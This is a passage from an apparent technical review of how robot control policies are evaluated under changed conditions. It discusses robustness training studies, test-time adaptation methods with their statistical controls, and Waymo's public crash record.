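Matching does not help if the lighting harms only one of the policies. The gap between the policies then varies from site to site, so adding sites can help more than adding trials at the same site, as with other groups of similar trials.

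This variety makes it hard for evaluators to tell why a policy did worse. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to change one condition at a time in RoboArena, such as the camera angle. A controlled stress test can isolate the effect of such a change, but possibly only for one room and a few objects.

Evaluators could combine the two approaches by making the same deliberate change at many sites. For example, each site could test two policies with and without a bright lamp, for a total of four trials. With 400 trials across 100 sites, evaluators could reliably detect an increase of about 27 percentage points in one policy's advantage over the other under glare, or a smaller increase if matching trials by site reduced the variation. That would be enough to confirm a large improvement in robustness but not a modest one.

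### Why votes do not give a failure rate

A ranking from pairwise votes shows which policy tends to do better, but even the top-ranked policy may fail most of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to every policy's ability doesn't change the predicted votes.

Suppose two policies fail in 1% and 2% of trials, their outcomes are independent, and evaluators prefer whichever policy succeeds. About 97% of comparisons are ties, and the better policy wins 67% of the rest. Two policies that fail in 98% and 99% of trials would produce the same vote shares, even though they would be useless to an operator who might use either of the first two.

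RoboColosseum has a less extreme example. Of the five policies in the open comparisons, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score in each of six task categories. Its expected score against a system of average ability, counting ties as half a win, ranged from 58% to 77%. But it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded whether each policy succeeded, which separates ties in which both policies succeed from ties in which both fail. This also gives a success rate, but only for the tasks the evaluators chose. In RoboColosseum, policies completed 30.7% of the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% of those they rated hardest, so a different mix of tasks could change the overall rate greatly. If evaluators set harder tasks as policies improve, the success rate could stay the same from year to year.

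## Does training for robustness improve performance under shift?

Developers mainly prepare a fixed policy for changed conditions by training it on a very broad set of demonstrations, in simulators whose conditions vary, or against worst-case disturbances. Large comparisons suggest that such training often raises success under shift, but the apparent gain can depend heavily on the baseline.

### How the methods work

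In **broad pretraining**, a developer trains one network on demonstrations of many tasks, often from many robots and rooms. The developer then usually fine-tunes the network by continuing to train it on demonstrations of the task the robot will do. The developer hopes that pretraining will have exposed the network to many kinds of lighting, objects and camera views before it learns that task.

**Domain randomisation** instead varies the simulator, drawing values such as mass, friction and motor strength from ranges chosen by the developer at the start of each practice run. The policy has to learn behaviour that works across those ranges. As with the camera shifts in stress tests, success inside the ranges is weak evidence that the policy will work outside them.

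In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. **Robust reinforcement learning** looks for the policy with the best result in the worst environment from a chosen set 𝒫:

max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)]

where J(π, P) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment P. Solving this exactly is rarely practical, so many methods train an opponent alongside the policy. In a method called RARL, the opponent pushes the robot with limited forces. In another, called ATLA, it distorts the robot's observations.

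Training for the worst case can reduce performance in ordinary conditions. Suppose one drone policy succeeds in 95% of flights in calm air and 40% in the strongest wind, while another succeeds in 88% and 70%. With success as the reward, the formula selects the second policy. Whether that policy is better overall depends on how often the wind is that strong, just as the choice between the two delivery robots depends on how often there is glare.

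### The Toyota Research Institute study

The most careful test of broad pretraining comes from the Toyota Research Institute. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Roughly 545 hours were their own, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from other groups' public data. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the policy on individual tasks for a pair of robot arms at a table.

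The baseline for each task was a policy with the same network design that learned only from that task's demonstrations. It trained on the task for more steps than the fine-tuned policy did (100,000 instead of 30,000 for real tasks, and 25,000 instead of 10,000 for simulated ones), so too few training steps are unlikely to explain any shortfall in the baseline's performance.

The researchers ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy had 50 real or 200 simulated trials per task and condition, apart from a few simulated trials lost to technical problems. They ran the real trials blind and in random order, and used sequential tests to compare the success rates.

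In simulation, the shifts mainly affected appearance. The researchers changed the lighting, the surroundings, the cameras and the colours or textures of objects, and in one group of tasks they added objects. On the real robots, they either moved the task to a robot station that had supplied none of the task's fine-tuning demonstrations, or replaced the objects with unfamiliar ones and added clutter.

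The table shows how often the fine-tuned policy had a significantly higher success rate than the baseline. Tasks are "familiar" if they appeared in the pretraining data and "new" otherwise. For the real robots under shift, each combination of task and type of shift counts separately.

| Tasks | Nominal conditions | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
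| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Familiar, real robot | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and long, real robot | 2 of 5 | Not reported |

When the researchers combined the tasks in each group, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better every time, including under both kinds of shift on real robots. This is good evidence that broad pretraining followed by fine-tuning improves success under moderate shift. However, the real-robot tests under shift covered only three short tasks: moving a kiwi to the centre of the table, turning a mug upright and pushing a coaster to a mug.

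The size of the benefit varied greatly between tasks. In nominal conditions on the real robot, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 82% of kiwi trials and the baseline in 44%, a difference of 38 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 21 to 55). On the mug task, the rates were 88% and 84%, which do not provide evidence of a difference.

Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. On a real task of setting a breakfast tray, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the steps than a baseline trained on all of them. The baseline never completed the whole task. This result comes from nominal conditions, so it doesn't show that pretraining helped under shift.

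Pretraining without fine-tuning was much less useful. On the familiar tasks, the policy that had only been pretrained did about as well as the baseline in simulation and with unfamiliar real objects, but worse on real robots in nominal conditions and at unfamiliar stations. It sometimes performed a different task from the one requested, which Barreiros and colleagues partly blame on the small network that processed its instructions.

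### Did pretraining help more under shift?

Barreiros and colleagues argue that the advantage of pretraining grew under shift, based partly on a rise from 3 to 10 in the number of significant wins on familiar simulated tasks. But a significant result shows only that a difference was large enough to detect in that experiment, so the count does not measure how large the differences were or whether they grew.

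In the other rows of the table, the share of significant wins on the real robots fell from two in three on familiar tasks to two in five under shift, and the count on long simulated tasks fell from three to one. These drops don't prove that pretraining helped less under shift, either. The real-robot comparisons had fewer trials, and success rates on the long simulated tasks were so low under shift that the policies had little room to differ. With partial credit for completed steps, the fine-tuned policy won on four of the five long simulated tasks, both with and without shift.

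Chance could also have contributed to the rise from 3 to 10 tasks with significant wins. If all three tasks with significant wins in nominal conditions were among the ten under shift, seven tasks gained a significant win and none lost one, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.016. If none of the three were among the ten, ten tasks gained a significant win and three lost one, and the p-value is about 0.09.

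A high baseline success rate can make a benefit hard to detect in nominal conditions, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Suppose pretraining halves the failure rate both in nominal conditions and under shift. If the baseline succeeds in 95% of nominal trials, the pretrained policy succeeds in 97.5%, and a standard test with 200 trials per policy would detect the difference only about 26% of the time. If the baseline succeeds in 60% of trials under shift, the pretrained policy succeeds in 80%, and the same test would almost always detect the difference. A count of significant results would therefore be much higher under shift, even though pretraining removed the same share of failures in both conditions.

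A ceiling effect cannot explain the results on every task, because the baseline succeeded in only 13.5% of kiwi trials and 19.5% of banana trials in nominal simulation. But on these tasks, the fine-tuned policy often failed in simulation because the robot did not move before time ran out.

This fault was worst when the task was to turn a cup upside down. In nominal conditions, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 33.5% of trials and the baseline in 68.5%. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of the fine-tuned policy's 200 trials. The fault did not appear on this task under shift. It probably arose because many simulated demonstrations began with a pause, which the policy learned to copy during pretraining.

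The fault therefore made pretraining look less useful in nominal conditions than under shift. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 67 of the 111 cup trials in which the robot moved, or about 60%. If it had succeeded at the same rate in the other 89, its average nominal success rate across the 16 familiar tasks would have been about 1.7 points higher, and its advantage would have grown by that much less under shift.

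A direct test of the claim needs a confidence interval for the difference in differences, which is how much the gap between the policies' combined success rates changes under shift. Barreiros and colleagues report that this gap widened in simulation, but they show the change only in plots and give no interval for it. With 3,200 simulated trials of each policy in each condition, the margin of error for the change would be at most about 3.5 points, treating the 16 tasks as fixed, so the simulated experiment was large enough to measure a fairly small extra benefit.

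The evidence from real robots is much less precise. All three familiar tasks were tested with unfamiliar objects, giving 150 trials of each policy in each condition. The margin of error is up to 16 points, so an extra benefit of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Others should be able to do both calculations with *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), which contains data files for the study's figures.

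### Limits of the Toyota results

The fine-tuned policy also did worse than the baseline on one familiar simulated task under shift, stacking plates from a rack. The researchers watched the trials and found no single cause. The policy was not significantly worse on any real-world task, although 50 trials would often be too few to detect a modest gap.

Barreiros and colleagues tested one checkpoint per method and acknowledge that their intervals leave out variation between training runs. This omission matters less for the combined results than for individual tasks, because each task had its own baseline and fine-tuned copy. But all the fine-tuned copies came from the same pretraining run, so the study cannot show how much a second pretraining run would have changed the results.

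After the evaluation, they also discovered that their code had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they corrected the error and retested the pretrained policy in simulation, without fine-tuning. The correction made little difference in nominal conditions, but under shift it improved the combined result and the results on 4 of 16 tasks. The original experiment may therefore have understated the benefit of pretraining under shift.

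The researchers did not correct the significance threshold for testing many tasks, which could have produced a few false positives across the study. But this is unlikely to explain ten wins out of 16. If the two policies had been equally good on every familiar simulated task, we would expect fewer than one significant result.

The choice of shifts limits the conclusions more. After informal tests with earlier policies, the researchers avoided shifts that would have made many trials fail, because failed trials give little information about which policy is better. This was sensible for comparing policies, but it means the results apply to moderate shifts. The simulated shifts also left out changes in friction, weight and motor strength.

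Some of the shifts were probably less new to the pretrained policy than to the baseline, because all seven real stations available for testing had supplied pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, the policy could have learned other tasks with the same cameras and table at an "unfamiliar" station, but the baseline had never been trained with them. The comparison is fair, since broad pretraining is meant to cover more conditions, but it is weaker evidence about stations that appear nowhere in the data. The unfamiliar objects provide a better test, because the researchers tried to choose ones absent from the pretraining data.

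### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a much wider range of training methods, but only in simulation. Its main experiment tested 14 robust reinforcement-learning algorithms and 6 standard ones on tasks such as running, reaching, moving through a maze and driving. Half of the 220 changed settings were for online algorithms, which practise in the simulator, and half for offline ones, which learn from a fixed set of recordings.

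Each algorithm had five training runs, with 20 trials of each resulting policy in each setting. This design accounts for variation between training runs, unlike the Toyota study. To combine tasks with different rewards, Chen and colleagues calculated a normalised score:

S = 100 × (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

where R is a policy's average result. R_min is usually the result of random actions and R_max that of an expert or a good reference policy. A gain of 5 on this scale is therefore 5% of the distance between the two, not a 5-point rise in success rate.

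The researchers grouped the settings into four levels of severity. Robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level, but their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, where operators would need robustness most. Scores fell in both groups as the shifts became more severe, so a floor effect may explain some of the narrowing, just as a ceiling effect could explain some of the Toyota result.

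Another likely reason is that the mild shifts resembled some of the training conditions. For the three running and hopping robots, the domain-randomisation method DR-SAC varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10% from their normal values during training. The mildest test level changed each by exactly 10%, the edge of that range, and the harshest changed each by 40%. Only the three harsher levels tested whether DR-SAC's benefit extended beyond its training conditions.

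As in LIBERO-RIG, the levels are only a rough guide to severity. On a reaching task, for example, cutting motor strength to a tenth of normal is at the third level and doubling it is at the fourth.

A method's intended purpose also did not fully predict its strengths. In separate tests on a hopping robot, DR-SAC did best among the online algorithms when the physics changed, as expected, but also when signals arrived late. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA designed for distorted observations, did best with distorted observations and also with disturbed actions. These rankings come from one simulated robot, but they are a reason to test a method against the shifts an operator expects instead of relying on its intended purpose.

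Chen and colleagues also tested their strongest online and offline algorithms under several changes at once. On the hopping robot, they combined changes in friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, noise and delay. On a robot arm, they combined physical changes with sensor noise, irregular timing and a moved goal. On each robot, both algorithms scored less than half as much as in nominal conditions.

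A policy can also succeed under shift in a way that would damage the robot. In a simulated drawer-opening task with conditions outside the training ranges, a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded about as often as one trained with SPiDR, a method that also penalises unsafe behaviour. The SPiDR policy succeeded in 99.6% of trials and kept the strain on the arm's joint limits within the allowed budget in 84%. The policy trained with domain randomisation exceeded that budget in every trial.

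### How the baseline changes the answer

A robust algorithm usually adds something to an existing one, called its base algorithm. If the base algorithm is already strong, the robust version may beat most standard algorithms even if the addition contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated two gains, one over the average of all six standard algorithms and one over the robust algorithm's own base. Four of the fourteen robust algorithms had no matching base algorithm in the experiment, so the second gain covers only the other ten.

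| What the method changes | Gain over all standard algorithms | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Methods with a matched base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online: how the policy learns | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online: the environment it practises in | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline: how the policy learns | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline: the recorded data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
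| Offline: predictions of future events | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

The last row is the clearest example, because all three of its methods use the same base algorithm, IQL. They beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but IQL by only 2.5, so IQL must have beaten that average by 7.3. About three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from choosing IQL, and the interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero.

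Training for robustness still improves performance by about 4.1 points on average across the ten methods with a matched base algorithm, mainly because of the online methods. These smaller figures are needed to judge whether the robustness training itself works. Someone choosing an algorithm may reasonably care about the larger figures, since they include the benefit of a good base algorithm.

Even the matched comparison is not completely even. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's official settings and point out that its original evaluation used the same budgets, but that does not remove the difference. ATLA and ATLA-SA are two of the three algorithms behind the 5.5-point gain in the table, so some of that gain may come from longer training. Running PPO for 5 million steps as well would show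 how much.

Researchers in image classification had already met this problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods meant to help classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs and paintings and then have to recognise sketches. Earlier studies had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare.

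Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested specialised methods under the same conditions as a baseline of ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training images. Once they had implemented and tuned the baseline carefully, it matched or beat the best specialised methods. This shows that years of reported improvements can largely disappear when the baseline receives the same care. It does not show that robustness training fails for robots, because classifiers do not act on the world and the methods were different.

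They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who picks the settings that work best on the test sketches has used information that would not be available before deployment.

The strength of the baseline also affects comparisons between fine-tuning methods for robots. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), also known as RL4VLA, studied a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In simulation, the model handled unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar instructions and changes in how the task had to be carried out better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The two methods did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed.

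That study found an advantage for reinforcement learning by comparing two particular training recipes. Better demonstrations or settings could strengthen the supervised policy and shrink the gap. Showing that reinforcement learning is inherently more robust would require finding the same advantage over the strongest supervised baseline that a similar amount of effort can produce.

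## Does adapting during deployment improve performance under shift?

Adaptation can help a robot handle shifts that its developers did not foresee in training. In simulation, it can recover much of the success lost to a hidden physical change. There is less evidence from real robots, and some studies lack the comparisons needed to show that adaptation caused the gain.

### Estimating a hidden physical change

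A robot can detect from its movement that a joint has weakened, which a camera cannot show. If an arm moves only half as far as commanded, the robot can estimate that the arm's response has halved and send larger commands.

Neural-Fly, a drone controller from 2022, is an early physical example. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at Caltech trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data from several wind speeds to learn patterns in the forces that wind exerts on a moving drone. The network stayed fixed in flight, and the controller updated only a small set of coefficients that determined how strongly each pattern applied. It calculated them from the drone's measured motion, without rewards or labels.

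The researchers flew the drone in a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, including winds stronger than any in the training data. They compared it with a conventional controller, two established adaptive controllers, and a version that adapted without the learned patterns. Caltech reported that Neural-Fly's path-following error was around 2.5 to 4 times smaller than that of comparable adaptive controllers without deep networks. This is good evidence of more accurate flight in controlled wind, but path error doesn't measure how often the drone fails.

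Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, applied a similar idea to simulated robot arms. Their method leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands:

1. The policy plans a short batch of movements and the robot carries them out.
2. A network trained on the normal robot takes the measured motion and calculates which commands would have produced it on that robot.
3. RoboAda weighs three explanations by how well each predicted the result. Either nothing has changed, or the robot scales and offsets every command, or its response depends on its state, as when a load appears after a grasp.
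4. It chooses the next commands to produce the planned motion under the weighted explanations.

Suppose each explanation m has a weight wₘ and a known gain aₘ, the ratio of actual to normal response. Without offsets, the command for a planned movement p is

x = p × Σ wₘaₘ / Σ wₘaₘ²

To move 0.4, a robot sends a command of 0.8 if it treats a halved response as certain, but only 0.48 if it gives equal weight to a halved and an unchanged response. The smaller command limits the damage when the apparent change is just noise.

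RoboAda has to carry out its first batch of movements without correction. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with PEA, a 30-step probe before each task. The arm pushes forward and back along one axis at a time. PEA estimates the gain from the size of the response, any delay from its timing, and any constant force from leftover displacement. On one group of simulated LIBERO tasks, the probe raised Cosmos Policy's success rate under unfamiliar physical shifts from 61.0% to 89.7%. However, a probe in empty air cannot measure the weight of an object the robot has not yet picked up.

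### Updating a vision-based policy

If the camera image changes, the policy may plan the wrong movement, and correcting the motor commands will not fix that. Some methods therefore update the policy itself.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo et al., 2026) presents SALT, a method that uses the overlap between a policy's successive plans. Many policies plan more movements than they carry out before planning again, so the unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the image blurs between the two plans, the old plan still comes from a clear image. SALT adjusts a small part of the policy to bring its new plan closer to the old one, then has the policy plan again. It repeats this with each corrected plan until the trial ends.

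SALT therefore needs a clear view earlier in the same trial. When the image was corrupted from the start, adaptation left success almost unchanged.

*Juno* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Juno-TTT, in which the robot instead practices the task 40 times in the changed conditions. Failed attempts are bad examples to imitate but still show what the robot's actions do, so the researchers use all the valid recordings to update a world model, which predicts the results of actions. They then train the policy on only the successful attempts, guided by the updated world model, and freeze the policy for testing.

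The table also includes TEMPO, a method for walking robots, and Verify, Act, Distill, a method that learns from practice. Both appear below.

| Method | What it changes | Information it uses during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | Coefficients in a wind model | Measured motion |
| RoboAda | Commands | Measured motion |
| PEA probe | Commands | 30 test steps before each task |
| TEMPO | Policy | Sensor readings and a value network from training |
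| SALT | Small part of the policy | Camera images and its own earlier plans |
| Juno-TTT | World model and policy | 40 practice trials per condition, with success labels |
| Verify, Act, Distill | Policy | 10 practice trials per task, with success labels |

Zhu and colleagues describe Juno-TTT as needing no task rewards, but a person or a system has to verify which practice trials succeeded. For a task that either succeeds or fails, that verification provides much the same information as a reward.

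### Controls for an adaptation claim

The baseline for an adaptation method is the same checkpoint with adaptation switched off. Even if the adapted policy clearly outperforms this frozen policy, the comparison does not show why.

Extra practice alone may improve a policy, whatever the adaptation method. *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) tested this with a partly trained policy on 40 LIBERO tasks without any shift. The method generates eight plans at a time, combines them using scores from a separate network, and trains the policy on the combined plans from successful trials. It raised success from 54.1% to 70.6%. Training the policy on its own successes, without the scoring network, raised success to 63.7%, which is 58% of the gain. Juno-TTT has no such control, so we cannot tell how much its world-model update adds to training on successful attempts.

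Extra computing time can also help a frozen policy. In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared SALT with BID, which never updates the policy but uses the unused part of the previous plan to choose among possible plans. With the GR00T N1.7 policy, SALT succeeded in 66.0% of trials with corrupted images, BID in 63.1% and the frozen policy alone in 58.7%. If each method's 1,000 trials are treated as independent, SALT's lead over BID has an approximate 95% interval of −1 to +7 points, so choosing better plans may work about as well as updating this policy. With SmolVLA, SALT led BID by 7.2 points (interval 3 to 12), which is stronger evidence for updating the policy.

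A test without shift can reveal a general gain or unintended harm. Juno-TTT raised success from 68.5% to 72.7% on four unshifted tasks in SIMPLER, with 384 trials of each version. The interval for this gain is about −1 to +10 points, so the gain could be due to chance. If it is real, practice improved the policy generally, which may also explain some of its gains under shift.

Finally, evaluators should retest the policy under nominal conditions after it has adapted. A policy that has adjusted to glare may do worse without glare than it did before adapting, a problem called forgetting.

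### Success against time since the shift

The success rate after adaptation leaves out the failures along the way. A recovery curve includes them by plotting success against the time or number of trials since the shift. If an adapting system succeeds with probability s(t) on trial t after the shift and the frozen one with probability b(t), the expected number of extra successes from adaptation is

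Σ [s(t) − b(t)]

with the sum running over every trial since the shift, including those after nominal conditions return.

Suppose we add an adaptation method to the original delivery robot, which succeeds in 70% of runs in glare. Its success rate falls to 60% for the first 20 runs in glare while it adjusts, then rises to 85%. When the glare ends, it succeeds in 90% of the next 20 runs instead of its usual 99%.

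| Period | Runs | Expected successes, frozen | Expected successes, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early glare | 20 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Later glare | 30 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| First runs after glare | 20 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| Total | 70 | 54.8 | 55.5 |

A test of only the later glare runs would show a 15-point improvement, but over all 70 runs, adaptation gains less than one delivery. Adaptation would be more useful if the glare lasted longer, and harmful if the glare usually ended within 20 runs.

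Measuring such a curve takes many separate shifts, because each shift provides only one first run, one second run, and so on. Estimating the success rate on the fifth run alone to within 10 percentage points could take 93 shifts. Averaging over blocks of runs reduces the number of shifts needed, though runs after the same shift are not independent.

Juno-TTT's published success rates exclude its practice trials. With noisy images, the robot succeeded in 40% of trials before adaptation and 65% afterwards. If it also succeeded in 40% of its 40 practice trials, its success rate over the first 100 trials with noisy images would be 55%. SALT's and RoboAda's scores include performance during adaptation, because both methods adapt within the scored trials.

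### Physical changes in simulation

RoboAda has the largest gains of the 2026 studies described here. Zhang and colleagues tested five policies under eleven hidden changes, including weak joints, delayed commands and a heavy load. Each policy ran 4,400 trials with RoboAda and 4,400 matched trials without it. Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%.

The improvements are too large to be due to chance. The smallest for any policy was 26.9 points, for π0. Even if the ten trials of each task under each change always ended the same way, leaving only 440 independent results per version, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

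The gain is less certain to extend to other changes. Several of the eleven changes scale or offset the commands, which is what RoboAda's second explanation describes. In a fairer test, which used friction and gravity errors that other researchers had designed, average success still rose from 36.3% to 65.1%. It rose from 59.0% to 72.4% when objects became 100 times heavier without looking different.

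RoboAda was developed on Cosmos Policy, which gained 48 points from it under the eleven changes. The other four policies gained between 27 and 36 points, so their results are probably a better guide to what a new policy would gain.

They also adapted seven existing methods to the same robot interface and tested them with Cosmos Policy on seven of the changes.

| Method | Success with physical shifts | Success without a shift |
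|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| ALRA | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| JEPA-TTT | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| RMA-style | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| AdaJEPA | 39.8% | 93.8% |
| TTT layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |

GrBAL raised Cosmos Policy's success rate by 19.3 points under shift and lowered it by 13.7 without one. It would therefore improve overall success only if more than about 42% of trials involved a shift like those tested. It also lowered unshifted success for the three other policies in the comparison, so the harm was not specific to Cosmos Policy. These results apply to versions of the adaptation methods that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, and none of the original methods was designed for policies that plan in batches.

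RoboAda does less harm partly because it allows for the possibility that nothing has changed. With random noise added to the commands, the frozen policy succeeded in 58.9% of trials and the full RoboAda method in 62.8%. A version of RoboAda that always assumed a scaled and offset response succeeded in 50.9%, because it treated the noise as a lasting change.

RoboAda's estimate of the robot's response reached the true value after four to six batches of movements. Its corrections added only about 1–2% to the computing time of each control step. But all of its experiments were in simulation, where measurements of the arm's motion may be cleaner than on a real robot.

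### Walking robots that keep adapting

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEMPO. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an action will lead to. They usually discard it before deployment. TEMPO keeps the critic fixed and uses it during deployment to update the policy towards actions for which it predicts high reward.

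A critic's predictions can be confident but wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so TEMPO also favours actions for which those predictions are more spread out. TEMPO concentrates its updates on recent situations with low predicted reward. The robot never receives the actual reward, which is used only for scoring.

In tests on simulated robots, TEMPO updated the policy as the robot walked. In eight combinations of added weight with slippery or rocky ground, averaged over six random seeds, it raised the reward by 26%, from 11.2 to 14.1. The same robot scored 25.6 on flat ground without added weight, so adaptation recovered about a fifth of the reward lost to the shifts.

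In another test, the added weight increased over time and was then removed. Back in nominal conditions, the adapted policy immediately matched the original policy's reward without further updates. This is direct evidence against forgetting in those simulated conditions. Few of the other studies checked for forgetting.

In a physical test, Alfarra and colleagues attached weights to two legs of a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and let it adapt for four minutes. They then scored how well it followed five movement commands, with five three-second trials of each. The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. Treating the five commands as independent gives an interval of 2.5 to 15.4 for the gain.

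This interval is too narrow as a guide to future use, because all 25 scored trials followed a single four-minute adaptation. A second adaptation might have gone better or worse, as two training runs of the same method can differ. The researchers also did not report testing the physical robot without the weights, so TEMPO may have corrected a general difference between the simulator and the real robot instead of the effect of the weights.

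### Visual changes on real robots

Zhu and colleagues tested Juno-TTT on a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. They reported no confidence intervals, so the ones below are Newcombe intervals calculated from their counts.

| Condition | Frozen | After adaptation | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 25 points (−5 to +50) |
| Changing light | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 points (−14 to +41) |

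Neither gain is statistically significant, and combining the two conditions gives a gain of 20 points with an interval of −2 to +39. The method may well work, but there were too few trials to tell. Reliably detecting gains of the observed sizes would take about 62 trials of each version in noise and 162 in changing light.

SALT has stronger evidence from real robots. Lee and colleagues tested each method in 240 trials, 20 for each combination of three tasks and four kinds of disruption. Two disruptions altered the camera image digitally. For the other two, the researchers switched off the room lights or covered a camera with mesh. Average task progress, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trials were independent, the margin of error is at most about 0.09, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But no method made meaningful progress when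 the lights went off during a block-stacking task.

In simulation, SALT raised SmolVLA's success with corrupted images from 43.9% to 53.2%, a gain of 9.3 points (5 to 14). In a control that trained the policy towards its own current plan instead of the older plan that SALT uses, success was 42.9%, slightly below the frozen policy. The benefit apparently came from the older plan, not from updating the policy as such.

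The evidence that SALT does no harm without a disruption is weaker. SmolVLA's success on clear images changed from 71.5% to 70.5% over 200 trials of each version. An unpaired interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 8, so a modest loss remains possible.

### Degradation and tuning

SALT and RoboAda discard what they have learned after each trial. This stops errors from building up over weeks of use, but the robot has to adapt again in each trial. Juno-TTT keeps its changes, and TEMPO can go on updating indefinitely, so both need much longer tests than any of those above to show that their performance holds up.

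Adapting during deployment can eventually make image classifiers perform worse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation methods on long sequences of images with gradually changing corruptions. All but one of the existing methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted, a problem that earlier benchmarks were too short to reveal. Resetting the classifier to its original state at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more complex methods.

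*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), found that the results of adapting image classifiers depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and that good settings were very hard to choose without labels from the test conditions. Even with the best settings, no method handled every common kind of shift.

Neither study shows that robots will degrade in the same way. A robot can measure the results of its actions, which gives it information that a classifier lacks, but it can also cause damage while a bad update takes effect. Developers should therefore choose the adaptation settings on one group of shifts and test them unchanged on another, as with any hidden stress test. They should also run the adapting robot long enough for slow deterioration to appear.

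### Where the gains are well supported

The evidence for adaptation is strongest when the robot can measure the shift directly in its own motion. RoboAda's simulated gains are too large and too consistent across policies to be due to chance, and Neural-Fly's wind-tunnel flights show that the general approach can work on a physical machine. For robot arms with hidden faults, evidence from a large trial on real hardware is still missing.

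SALT's real-robot trials are evidence of a moderate benefit when a disruption begins partway through a task, but they do not support using it on a robot that starts work in poor light. Results so far for TEMPO on physical robots and Juno-TTT under visual changes are promising, but there are too few to tell whether either method helps in those settings.

A convincing test of Juno-TTT in changing light would repeat the adaptation. Ten separate adaptations, each with 40 practice trials and 20 scored ones, would take 600 trials, and the frozen policy would need another 200. At three minutes per trial, the test would take one robot about 40 hours. It could detect a 15-point gain if the ten adaptations produced similar policies, and it would also show whether they did. Another 20 hours would allow 200 trials of the adapted policies and 200 of the frozen one in ordinary light, which is enough to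 detect a large loss from forgetting but not a small one.

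## What do crash records from public roads show?

Driverless taxis complete far more trials than a laboratory could run, in traffic and weather that no evaluator chose. US operators must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo has the longest public record, and its cars crash much less often than human drivers on similar streets. But in 2025 and 2026 Waymo issued recalls because its cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes.

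### Waymo's record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crash count with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
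| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Even in the first row, which rests on three crashes, luck can't realistically explain why Waymo's rate is below the human rate by this measure.

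The total distance is now close to the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo still considers its mileage too small to compare death rates separately.

The reduction in injury crashes varies between cities.

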